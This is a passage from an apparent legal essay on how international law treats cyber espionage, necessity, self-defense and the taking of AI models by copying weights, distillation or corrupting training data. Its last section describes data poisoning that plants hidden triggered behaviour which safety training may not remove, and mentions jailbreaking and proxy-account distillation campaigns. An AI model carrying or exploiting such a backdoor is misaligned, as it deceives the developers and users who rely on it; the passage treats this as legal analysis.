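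Officials would also have to consider whether they could block the malware's communications, install a security update or get help from the server's host country. Yamaguchi argues that entering the server can still be the only way if these measures would not adequately protect against the danger. He recommends planning responses in advance, which would help Japan show that it considered the alternatives. He also cites Lahmann's *The plea of necessity in cyber emergencies* (2023) on the risk of hindsight bias, where a court finds an alternative obvious that officials could not reasonably have identified during the attack.

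### Necessity after a theft

Necessity fits espionage less well than sabotage. If intruders are still copying files from a ministry, the ministry can often stop them by disconnecting the affected machines. That may be expensive and halt its work for days, but it means that breaking into a foreign server is not the only option. The ministry would have a better case if disconnecting the machines would endanger people, for example by disabling air traffic control.

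Once data has been stolen, the loss of secrecy is no longer an imminent peril, so the victim state has to show what someone is about to do with the data. Suppose thieves have copied the names of a country's undercover agents to a rented server abroad and plan to sell the list the next morning. Germany counts protecting citizens from serious physical harm as an essential interest. If the host country cannot help in time and the agents cannot get to safety, deleting the list could be the only way to protect them.

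The plea would be weaker if the thieves had taken passwords to a power grid's control system. An attack on the grid could kill people, but the operator can make the stolen passwords useless by changing them.

The harm from stolen submarine sonar plans is slower and harder to undo, and the ICJ did not rule out the plea for perils that develop slowly. The victim would still have to show that serious harm was certain and that deleting the plans would prevent it. If the thief has already sent copies to several research institutes, wiping one server will not protect the submarines. The plea is therefore most useful in the short time between the theft and the spread of the copies, but the victim may not know about the theft by then.

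For most commercial thefts, the plea would fail at an earlier stage. A turbine manufacturer may lose billions in sales without endangering the basic functioning of the state. The theft of an AI model could pose a graver peril if the model gave the thief dangerous abilities.

Japan's government has linked its new powers to data theft. On 26 October 2026, after several thefts of personal information from Japanese companies, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the government would choose among all available responses, including neutralization, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Says Active Cyber Defense Will Be Used Strategically*. A leak of customer records would rarely justify the plea, since banks and police can reduce the risk of fraud by lawful means. Japan would have a much stronger argument if the same hackers were about to use their server to disable hospitals, but that argument would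 be based on the coming attack, not the stolen records.

### Poor security as a contribution to the peril

Many intruders exploit weaknesses that the victim could have fixed. Yamaguchi notes that a state would face criticism if it invoked necessity after an attack that an available security update would probably have prevented. The ICJ's reference to an "act or omission" in the Danube case suggests that failing to install the update can count as contributing to the situation of necessity.

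Not every mistake should defeat the plea, because the Commission requires a contribution that is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". A ministry that misses one update among thousands has probably not contributed enough, but one that ignores repeated warnings for a year and leaves its most sensitive files exposed might have. An innocent country whose server the victim wants to enter could fairly ask why it should bear the consequences of the victim's neglect, though the same complaint would seem odd coming from the thief.

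A private company's carelessness does not automatically count as the state's. The state might still have contributed if it knew of a dangerous weakness in a critical company and did not use its powers to have it fixed. This should be harder to establish than neglect by a ministry, since states cannot supervise every computer on their territory.

### Force and compensation

Necessity cannot justify an armed attack on the hackers. Article 26 of the ILC Articles prevents a state from using the plea to excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. Some uses of force may be too minor to count as aggression, but the Commission says Article 25 is not intended to cover matters that the rules on force already regulate. A state must therefore justify any use of force under those rules.

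Older practice can be misleading. In 1837 British forces entered American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship carrying recruits and supplies to rebels in Canada. The Commission regards this as a case of necessity, but the law on force was very different then. Belgium also invoked necessity for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, though the UN Security Council did not discuss it in those terms.

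Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) raises a similar objection to the Japanese laws, arguing that neutralizing a foreign server could count as a prohibited preemptive act of war. That seems unlikely if officials delete a malicious program and leave the rest of the server working. The concern would be more serious if the operation shut down a power station that depended on the server. Yamaguchi recommends technical tests beforehand, like those the FBI ran before removing Chinese-linked malware from routers in the United States.

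A state that successfully pleads necessity may still owe compensation. Article 27 leaves open whether it must compensate others for their material losses, and Hungary accepted in the Danube case that necessity would not release it from that duty. If Japan deleted malware from the server used in the attack but accidentally disabled an innocent company's systems on the same machine, it might owe compensation to the host country. If it entered a server that had no connection to the attack, the plea would probably fail, since entering that server could not have averted the peril.

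## When a cyber operation permits self-defense

Countermeasures and the plea of necessity cannot justify force, so a victim state that wants to bomb a foreign hacking unit needs another legal ground. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Force is lawful if the other state consents or the Security Council authorizes it, but a state that spied will almost certainly not consent, and the Council is unlikely to authorize an attack over stolen files. The remaining ground is Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs".

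Both articles apply to cyber operations. In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) reviewed governments' official statements and found none that exempts cyber operations from the ban on force. Cuba has been wary of extending self-defense to them, but three UN expert reports confirm that the whole Charter applies. Governments disagree about how much harm, and what kind, an operation must cause.

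### The gap between force and an armed attack

In *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (*Nicaragua v. United States*), the International Court of Justice held that only the "most grave" uses of force are armed attacks. An armed attack differs from lesser violence, such as a "mere frontier incident", in its "scale and effects". The United States had mined Nicaraguan ports and attacked a naval base and patrol boats. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose rebels Nicaragua was allegedly arming. The judges rejected that defense by twelve votes to three, reasoning that giving weapons to rebels might be an unlawful use of force but was not an armed attack.

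The Court returned to the distinction in *Oil Platforms* (2003). In 1987, during the Iran-Iraq war, a missile hit a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and the next year an American warship struck a mine. The United States blamed Iran and attacked Iranian oil platforms after each incident. The Court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack, so the threshold is not always very high. But the United States had to prove that Iran was responsible, and the Court found its evidence insufficient for both the missile and the mine.

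A state can therefore suffer unlawful force and still have no right to use force in reply. In a separate opinion in *Oil Platforms*, Judge Bruno Simma proposed letting the victim answer lesser force with limited, proportionate force. A minority of the Tallinn Manual's experts favored his approach. It would help a state facing repeated small attacks, but it is hard to reconcile with the ILC Articles, which exclude force from countermeasures.

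The United States sees no gap between a use of force and an armed attack. It maintains that any illegal use of force can be an armed attack, and relies on necessity and proportionality to limit the response. Schmitt and Pakkam call this position an outlier because no other state has publicly adopted it for cyber operations. Finland wants to preserve the distinction because the Charter's purpose is to prevent armed conflict from escalating. That is a good reason, but the distinction leaves a state without a right of self-defense against an opponent that deliberately keeps its use of force below the threshold of an armed attack.

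The American view does little to help a victim of espionage, who must still show that the other state used force. The United States looks mainly for death, injury or significant destruction, so even under its view, a state cannot respond with armed force merely because another state copied its files.

### The Tallinn rules on force

Under Rule 69 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that qualifies as one. Rule 71 also uses scale and effects to determine whether an operation is an armed attack, which gives the target state a right to self-defense. Rule 72 requires any force used in self-defense to be necessary and proportionate, and Rule 73 extends the right to imminent attacks.

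These rules predate the 2017 edition. Jensen, one of the experts for both editions, writes in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) that the part on peace and security comes mostly from the first edition, which dealt with cyber warfare. The experts had to agree unanimously on each rule, and the commentary records their disagreements.

The clearest cases of force involve physical harm. In 2012 the United States gave as examples triggering a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. The experts agreed that an operation that kills people or destroys property can be an armed attack, and that gathering intelligence or stealing data by cyber means is not. They disagreed about whether Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, amounted to an armed attack. Iran did not publicly call it one.

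### A large data theft under the eight factors

The experts agreed only that theft is not an armed attack, so a victim could still argue that a very large theft is a use of force. For operations that cause no physical damage, the manual lists eight factors: severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, measurability of effects, military character, state involvement and presumptive legality. The experts meant these as a guide to how governments would probably classify an operation, not as legal criteria. Denmark has endorsed them as useful reference points.

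Under the Tallinn Manual, severity is the most important factor in judging whether a cyber operation is a use of force, and the only one that can decide the question alone. Physical harm above a trivial level is enough, while mere inconvenience never is. Between these extremes, an operation is more likely to count the more it affects critical national interests. The 2015 theft of US personnel records, which covered more than 21 million people, is a good test of this standard.

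The American government's best argument is that the theft did affect such interests. A foreign service could use the records to identify officials with debts or relatives abroad and put pressure on them. But the theft itself injured nobody, and the government still had its files. The loss of secrecy made the country more vulnerable to later spying, which is a serious harm but very different from the damage a bomb does. If that harm were severe enough to make the theft a use of force, many ordinary intelligence successes would be uses of force too.

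The harm was also neither immediate nor direct. States react more strongly to sudden harm because it leaves no time for a peaceful solution, whereas a foreign intelligence service might exploit personnel files over decades. The harm was indirect because the service would still have to choose a target, approach that person and succeed in recruiting them, while an explosion causes harm without further decisions.

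The operation's invasiveness supports the victim's claim that it was a use of force, since the intruders entered a government system and took sensitive records. But the manual warns against giving this factor too much weight, because espionage is often highly invasive without amounting to force. Even disabling security software to record what someone types would probably not qualify.

Measurability is of limited use to the victim because the size of a theft is much easier to measure than the harm. The manual gives the number of stolen confidential files as an example of a measurable effect, and investigators could estimate that number. However, not every one of the 21 million stolen records represents an injury, and nobody can say how many officials a foreign service recruited because of the files.

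The theft had little military character, because the target was a civilian personnel office and the purpose seems to have been intelligence gathering. Stealing the plans of a warship would have a more military character. If China was behind the theft, as American officials suspected, state involvement would strengthen the victim's case. The Congressional Research Service (2024) explains that other states are more likely to see an operation as a use of force when it is more closely connected to a government. But that connection does not make copying files more violent.

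Under the factor of presumptive legality, the manual considers acts that international law does not generally prohibit, including espionage, less likely to count as force. A member of the African Union would reject that premise, since the union regards all unauthorized access as unlawful. Even if the access is unlawful, it is not necessarily a use of force, because a state can violate sovereignty without using force, as it does when its police secretly question a witness abroad.

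The theft satisfies some of the factors, but the number satisfied does not determine whether it is a use of force. Most of the factors describe how harm arises, who causes it or how easily others can see it, and they cannot make up for the lack of sufficiently severe harm. Stealing more files would not by itself make the theft a use of force.

### Economic harm without physical damage

Some governments think that a cyber operation can be a use of force, or even an armed attack, without physically damaging anything. France's 2019 position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, goes furthest, listing operations that cause "substantial loss of life or considerable physical or economic damage" as possible armed attacks. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had said as clearly that economic harm alone could be enough.

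The Netherlands is more cautious. It does not rule out calling a cyber operation a use of force under Article 2(4) if its financial or economic impact is "very serious". But the Dutch government says there is no international consensus on whether an operation that causes no deaths, physical damage or destruction can be an armed attack under Article 51. A victim state that relied on the Dutch position might therefore establish an unlawful use of force and still have no right to respond with force.

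Norway says digital sabotage of a state's banking system might be a use of force if it causes widespread economic effects and destabilization. Denmark does not rule out that economic or political coercion could count as force, and gives the example of an operation that makes a financial system malfunction. Finland says the question of a financial collapse deserves further study.

The Charter's drafting history weighs against treating economic harm as force. CCDCOE's *Use of force* explains that the drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force. States debated economic pressure again before the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, and still left it out. But in 1945 nobody could shut down a country's banks through a computer network. If a state can now do with malware what once required bombing them, it seems reasonable to judge the operation by its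 effects. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether a cyber operation that crashes the New York Stock Exchange would permit self-defense. Some did not regard financial loss as the right kind of damage, while others thought the catastrophic effects were enough.

Even the broader view does not seem to cover losses caused by copying information. France mentions economic damage, then describes a failure of critical infrastructure with consequences "liable to paralyse whole swathes of the country's activity", and compares the effects to those of conventional weapons. The Norwegian and Danish examples also involve systems that stop working properly. When a spy copies turbine designs, the factory keeps making turbines, and any loss of sales may take years to appear.

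Even a large economic loss from theft does not seem enough to justify self-defense, because an embargo can do the same damage and governments have generally not treated embargoes as force. Suppose thefts from an entire industry eventually put 100,000 people out of work. That might be worse for the country than a week without banks. But it would be odd to let the state launch missiles because a foreign competitor used stolen designs, when it could not do so if the other government had closed its market.

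Emptying a central bank's accounts would come closer to permitting self-defense than copying data would, because the victim would lose the money itself and payments across the country might fail.

Victims of military espionage could also cite France's position that "penetrating military systems in order to compromise French defence capabilities" could be a use of force. A navy that lost the plans of its submarines' sonar could argue that the theft had compromised its defense. But the phrase describes disabling a radar much better than copying plans, and Poland's similar example is the deactivation of a missile defense system. If France meant to include copying, much of what military intelligence services do to one another would be a use of force. France also says that not every use of force is an armed attack, so the navy would still have to show that the theft met that higher threshold.

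### Small incidents and malware with two uses

The Tallinn experts accepted that a victim state can add related incidents together when judging whether it has suffered an armed attack, even if none is grave enough alone. The same attacker, or attackers acting in concert, must have carried them out. France and Singapore agree, and NATO's leaders declared in 2023 that a cumulative set of malicious cyber activities could reach the level of an armed attack. In *Oil Platforms*, however, the ICJ considered the incidents that the United States attributed to Iran together and still did not find an armed attack of the gravity that *Nicaragua* required.

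Counting several cyber operations together helps a state claim self-defense only if each one contributes a relevant kind of harm, such as physical damage. Ten operations that each damage a small power station might together amount to an armed attack, but even ten thousand thefts may not. In a mixed campaign, the victim could count the destructive operations together. The thefts might help show that the same group was responsible, but they would not add to the physical damage.

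Malware that could be used for either spying or sabotage raises the question of when a state may treat it as an attack. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*, someone copies eight months of vaccine research and clinical trial data from a state-run hospital that is also the country's main virus testing center. Investigators cannot rule out that the intruder still has access, so the hospital has to consider both what the intruder has taken and what the intruder might do next.

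The manual distinguishes malware that goes off automatically from malware that waits for a command. The experts compared planting a logic bomb, a program that goes off when certain conditions occur, to laying mines in a shipping lane if those conditions are likely to occur. The victim may then face an imminent attack. If the malware waits for a command and the intruder has only acquired the ability to attack, an attack is not yet imminent. It becomes imminent if the intruder decides to attack and the victim must act or lose the chance to defend itself effectively.

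This distinction is sensible but may be very hard to apply. Code that copies files every night looks like spying, but the intruder may be able to replace it with a destructive program in minutes. As with the plea of necessity, evidence of the intruder's plans would help more than the code alone. Without such evidence, the hospital should remove the malware and the government should assume the intrusion is espionage.

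Spying can also cause damage by accident, for example if a badly written tool crashes a hospital's systems and patients die. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that an operation with grave enough effects could be an armed attack regardless of intent, but some disagreed. The answer may matter less in practice than it seems, because a victim that knows the crash was an accident would struggle to show that it needs force to prevent another one.

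### When an attack is imminent

Article 51 refers to an armed attack that "occurs", but many governments think a state may defend itself before an attack begins. The traditional test comes from the British raid on the *Caroline* in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote to Britain in 1842 that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

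Most of the Tallinn experts found this unworkable for cyberattacks, which can arrive without warning and do their damage in seconds. They preferred a test often called the last window of opportunity, which lawyers developed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under this test, a state may act if the attacker is "clearly committed to launching an armed attack" and the victim will otherwise lose its chance to defend itself effectively. Australia supports the test and asks whether a state must wait until the split second before a devastating cyberattack.

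Other governments are more restrictive. Germany says that striking a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack is not lawful self-defense. France would use force before an attack that is about to happen "in an imminent and certain manner" but rejects preventive self-defense, as does Brazil. The African Union calls the subject controversial and favors a narrow reading of the exceptions to the ban on force.

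The last-window test relaxes the requirement that the attack be close in time, but the other state must still have decided to attack. A state that steals missile designs or a list of software flaws may become more dangerous without deciding to attack. The Tallinn experts took a similar view of threats. In their example, a state starts building the capability for massive cyber operations against a rival at a time of high tension. That alone is not a threat of force, but it becomes one if the state's leader announces that the state will use the capability against its rival.

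Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen apply this reasoning to artificial intelligence in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They consider China's development of AI "extremely unlikely" to be a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, so the United States could not respond in self-defense. They were not writing about stolen technology, but theft does not seem to change this part of the analysis, because how a state acquired a capability does not determine whether it has decided to attack anyone.

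Critics of this rule can fairly object that if a hostile government is about to obtain a weapon that could destroy another country, waiting for evidence of a decision to use it may mean waiting too long. Israel has made this argument about nuclear programs.

### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel said Iraq meant to make nuclear weapons to use against it. Israel also said it had to act before the reactor began operating, because bombing the reactor later could spread radioactive material over the city. Two decades later, lawyers named this kind of reasoning a last-window argument.

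In Resolution 487, adopted unanimously on 19 June 1981, the Security Council condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted in favor, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that it did so only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The resolution is therefore strong evidence that this strike was unlawful, but slightly weaker evidence that every state rejected preventive force in principle.

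States were much more divided in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites and the United States then bombed three nuclear facilities. Israel argued that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense, to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and remove the danger of an Iranian bomb. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while Russia and China condemned the attacks. French President Emmanuel Macron said the American strikes had no legal basis, even though France shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The Council had condemned the attack on Osirak, but it did not condemn these attacks.

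Many international lawyers considered the strikes unlawful. Marko Milanovic argued that there was no sign Iran had decided to attack Israel with a nuclear weapon it did not yet have. Defenders replied that Israel did not have to prove a new attack was imminent, because the two countries had exchanged missile fire in 2024 and were already in an armed conflict. That argument has some merit, but a state that has been at peace with its target could not use it.

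The wider war that the United States and Israel began on Iran on 28 February 2026 is also a poor test of whether a capability alone can count as an attack, because all three countries had exchanged fire the year before. Political support for Israel in 2025 may suggest that some governments have become more tolerant of preventive strikes, but tolerating a strike does not mean accepting a legal rule that permits it, and several of these governments avoided calling the strikes lawful.

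Even if the law moved toward Israel's view, Israel's argument would still depend on a weapon that could kill a very large number of people and on a long record of hostility. Most stolen secrets give the thief no comparable weapon. Possible strikes over a stolen AI model need separate treatment because the model's abilities would matter.

### Limits on force and the duty to report

A state that has suffered an armed attack still has to show that it needs force. Under Rule 72, it may not use force if firewalls, other defensive measures or milder cyber operations would reliably stop the attack. In *Oil Platforms*, the ICJ was not satisfied that the US attacks on the platforms were necessary, partly because the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on them. The Court also found the 1988 attack disproportionate because it was part of a much larger operation in response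 to the mining of one ship, which had not sunk or lost any crew.

Proportionality limits force used in self-defense to what the victim needs to end the attack and prevent further ones. The victim need not match the original attack or use the same means, so it may answer a cyberattack with missiles. Poland points out that a right to respond only with cyber operations would be of little use against an attacker that hardly depends on computers.

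These conditions would rule out force in response to most data thefts, even if they counted as armed attacks. Once the copying is over, force cannot repel it or make the secrets confidential again. If the copying is still going on, the victim can usually disconnect its machines instead. If an operation steals designs and also kills factory workers, the victim could use force to stop further deadly attacks, but it could not bomb a competitor's factory merely because the stolen designs are there.

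The evidence must also be strong. The Netherlands requires adequate proof of where the attack came from and convincing proof of who was responsible. Governments disagree about whether self-defense is available against criminals or terrorists without state backing. Brazil says it is not, and France generally agrees, while Germany, Denmark and Poland accept that non-state groups can commit armed attacks.

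Article 51 requires a state to report its use of self-defense to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ said that the absence of a report may indicate that a state did not believe it was acting in self-defense. The Tallinn Manual takes the view that a state does not lose the right by failing to report, but the failure still breaches the Charter. The duty makes it hard for a government to destroy foreign servers secretly, because it has to tell the Council that it used force and explain what armed attack it was responding to.

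## Which ways of taking an AI model would be unlawful

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Besides the weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. RAND thinks a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

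A developer that offers its model online can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model for hacking or weapons research without the developer knowing. The commercial gain may be smaller. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Banerjee also thinks weights alone reveal little about how to build the next model. Stolen weights are therefore probably more useful to an intelligence service than to most companies.

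The developer cannot undo the loss. Retraining its own model does not affect the stolen copy, which the thief can duplicate at almost no cost. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. But the developer still has its model, and its customers may notice no change.

States' views on sovereignty lead to different answers about whether four ways of taking a model are unlawful. The British and American answers below are inferences from those governments' general statements on cyber operations.

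| Act | Pure sovereignty | Effects threshold | UK position | US position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A military unit copies the weights remotely | Unlawful | Lawful if nothing stops working | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| A recruited employee copies them inside the country | Unlawful | Probably unlawful | Unclear | Probably lawful |
| Companies distill the model through purchased or fraudulent accounts | No breach unless a state is responsible; arguable if it is | No breach | No breach | No breach |
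| A state's intruder also corrupts training data | Unlawful | Arguably unlawful | Unlawful only if coercive | Arguably unlawful |

### A military unit copies the weights remotely

Suppose a military unit of state B breaks into an AI developer in state A over the internet and copies the weights of the developer's best model. The unit is an organ of B, so attribution is easy once A has traced the intrusion, and the dispute is about whether B breached international law. A member of the African Union would regard the unauthorized access itself as the breach.

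Under the effects threshold, the copying is lawful because the developer's servers keep working. Copying a defense ministry's own model would probably be lawful too. Defense is a governmental function, but the ministry could still use its model.

If the developer shuts the model down for a week to find the intruder, State A can use Austria's argument that the shutdown is an effect of the spying. That might establish a breach, but State B could reply that it owes compensation only for the week's lost business, not for the model.

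Britain does not accept a rule of sovereignty that hacking can violate, so to call the theft unlawful it would have to show that it was a prohibited intervention. But Kurosaki points out that the theft takes a strategic asset from a state without compelling its government to change any decision. The United States has slightly more room to object, because it denies only that there is an "absolute prohibition" on remote operations. It could argue that the loss of a frontier model is far from trivial, but it would then have to explain why it made no legal complaint over the 2015 theft of its personnel records.

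### A recruited employee copies them inside the country

B might instead pay an engineer at the company to carry the weights out. If the engineer acts on B's instructions, the theft is attributable to B, and most of the Tallinn Manual's experts would say that B violated A's sovereignty by using an agent on A's territory.

Britain's objection to a rule of sovereignty concerns cyber operations, so it could still complain about a foreign agent on its soil. The United States would find this harder, because Paul Ney's 2020 defense of espionage covered some intrusions into foreign territory. If one of B's diplomats recruited the engineer, A would have a much simpler claim under diplomatic law, whatever its view of sovereignty.

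It is hard in practice to show that a government was behind the employee. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models, as The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports. Prosecutors showed that he had applied to a Chinese government talent program and had said he meant to benefit entities that the government controls.

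A thief who intended to benefit a foreign government can be convicted of economic espionage in the United States, but that intention alone does not make the theft legally attributable to the government. Attribution depends on the government's own role in the theft.

The evidence of state involvement was weaker still in a case from October 2026. American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations after the company found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security, but Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, found no allegation that a foreign government had directed him. OpenAI said it had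 lost no weights. The engineer is presumed innocent, and the United States would need much more than a conviction to make a claim against another state.

### Companies distill the model through accounts

A company can also gain some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, it sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Lee (2026), in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, says the legality of distilling someone else's model depends on how the company got access and what contracts or statutes restrict it.

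A distilled model is worth less than stolen weights. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged in a White House memo of 23 April 2026 that distilled models match the originals only on selected tests, though at a fraction of the cost, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Asia Times quotes him describing tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).

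According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memo called the campaigns "acts of malicious exploitation" and promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The phrase is a serious accusation but does not name any breach of international law.

On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a more detailed accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American models since at least late 2024. They also said Moonshot had used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

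The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of proxies called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. CNN reports that Anthropic has separately accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

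#### Why awareness is not attribution

The agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Even certain awareness would not make the distillation an act of China, because a government can know what a company is doing, and approve of it, without instructing, directing or controlling it. Awareness alone would also not breach the 2015 political commitment between the United States and China, under which neither government would "knowingly support" commercial cyber theft.

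Nor has China adopted the companies' conduct as its own. It has defended distillation in general while denying the specific accusations.

China's awareness of the distillation would matter more if the United States complained that China had failed in a duty of due diligence by not stopping the companies. But the United States denies that this duty binds states in cyberspace, and it would still have to show that the distillation would breach international law if the Chinese government did it itself.

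#### Distillation by a military unit

Some distillers are state organs. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, researchers from a Chinese military intelligence and cyberwarfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could handle sensitive code inside military networks. When researchers in a military unit do this as part of their work, their conduct is attributable to China.

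The United States would still have to show a breach of international law. The unit distilled the model by sending text to a commercial service and collecting the replies. This didn't stop anything from working or coerce a government, so the United States has no claim under either the effects threshold or the British position. The American agencies call distillation a legitimate technique but object to how the Chinese companies use it.

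The strict view of sovereignty makes the question harder. The African Union prohibits a state's "unauthorized access" to foreign systems, and a developer could say it never authorized a user who lied about being in China. This argument seems stronger when the user opened the account with a false identity than when the user only broke a rule about how to use the model's answers. But if a false name were enough, a foreign official who used one to read a newspaper's website would violate the sovereignty of the country where the server is. A supporter of the strict view would probably require something closer to a break-in, such as using stolen passwords.

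Extracting what a developer deliberately hides might also qualify. OpenAI says it stopped an effort to obtain its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). That reasoning is also more plausibly a trade secret than the answers OpenAI sells to the public. For either, a victim relying on TRIPS would still have to show that the agreement covers a state's conduct abroad.

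#### Why breaking the terms of use is not enough

The September advisory repeatedly accuses the Chinese companies of violating American companies' terms of use. Those terms are a contract, which, as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes, binds only the parties to it. So China did not agree to Anthropic's terms when a company in Beijing opened an account. Even the company's own liability is hard to establish if it used proxies, because the developer has to work out who the customer was.

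The answer would be much the same if a ministry had opened the account. The International Law Commission says in its commentary that a state's breach of a contract is not, by itself, a breach of international law. The developer could sue the ministry, but the broken term alone would not give the developer's home state a claim. If it did, a company could create new international obligations for foreign governments by changing the terms on its website. The home state might have a claim if the courts of the ministry's country denied the developer justice.

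#### China's denial

The day after the advisory appeared, China's government said the accusations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce described distillation as a neutral and common method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The spokesperson accused the United States of double standards and objected to American user agreements that exclude whole regions. Moonshot had earlier denied that Kimi K3's improvement came from distillation and attributed it to changes in the model's architecture.

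The comparison with American companies is only partly fair. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so an American company that distills those models may have permission. The spokesperson's legal point is stronger, because the American accusation rests mainly on private contracts. Chinese officials gave a slightly different answer in private, saying at a July meeting in Chengdu that they were open to acting where conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property. An American official told Reuters that they made no concrete commitments (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*).

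### An intruder also corrupts training data

An intruder who can copy a developer's files may also be able to change them. In data poisoning, an attacker alters a model's training data so that the model learns hidden, harmful behavior. Kurosaki cites research finding that an attacker could have poisoned part of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. Other researchers found that a poisoned model can behave normally until a trigger appears, and that safety training may fail to remove the harmful behavior or may even hide it.

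Under pure sovereignty, the break-in itself is unlawful. Kurosaki thinks the effects threshold offers little protection, because there is no physical damage and nobody can demonstrate the harm until the trigger appears, perhaps years later. A victim would also struggle to prove interference with governmental functions, because it would have to trace a later failure in a tax office or an army to a few altered files.

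But this seems to be mostly a problem of evidence. If a manufacturer sells a car whose brakes fail when they receive a certain radio signal, the car is defective before anyone sends the signal. Kurosaki accepts that a supporter of the effects threshold could say the same of a poisoned model. The poisoning may then have been unlawful from the start, even if the victim learned of it much later. Mere copying leaves the victim's model unchanged, so no later discovery could show that it was unlawful on this basis.

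The victim's case would be strongest if the developer had to retrain the model from scratch, which could cost as much as the original training and resembles replacing damaged equipment. The case is weaker if the developer finds the altered files before using them and restores a backup. A hidden trigger also resembles dormant malware, about which the Tallinn experts disagreed, so a government could accept the effects threshold and still deny that any breach occurred before the model misbehaved.

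The United States would have a stronger claim against poisoning a model than against copying one, because its position leaves more room to object to operations that have real effects. In Britain's view, secretly changing a model's behavior does not by itself deprive a government of free choice. That could change if the poisoned model ran hospital computers or counted votes and the attacker used the trigger to disrupt that work.

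Pure sovereignty also has a gap that Kurosaki does not discuss. It forbids unauthorized access, but an attacker can poison a model's training data without entering the developer's network. Developers collect much of that data from public websites, so the attacker can publish poisoned pages on its own site and wait for a developer to download them. Pure sovereignty does not obviously cover this method, and the victim might still have to rely on the harmful effects to show a violation.

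A successful claim over poisoning would not make the copying unlawful under the effects threshold. If B's intruder copies the weights and then corrupts the data for the next model, A could demand that B pay to repair the data and any damaged model, but would have no right to demand that B delete the stolen weights.

### Whether the value of AI models changes the law

Kurosaki argued in July 2026 that governments with large spy services created this difficulty for themselves. In his account, every state weighs protection from foreign hackers against freedom to hack others. Britain and the United States valued that freedom highly, so they did not accept a strict rule of sovereignty. Governments that see a violation of sovereignty only when an intrusion causes certain effects took a middle position.

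Kurosaki counts nearly 130 national programs, in more than 50 countries, to build AI free from foreign control. If a foreign state copied the weights or training data behind such a program, a government that requires effects for a breach would have no clear breach to cite and so no basis for countermeasures. It could rely only on retorsion or the plea of necessity.

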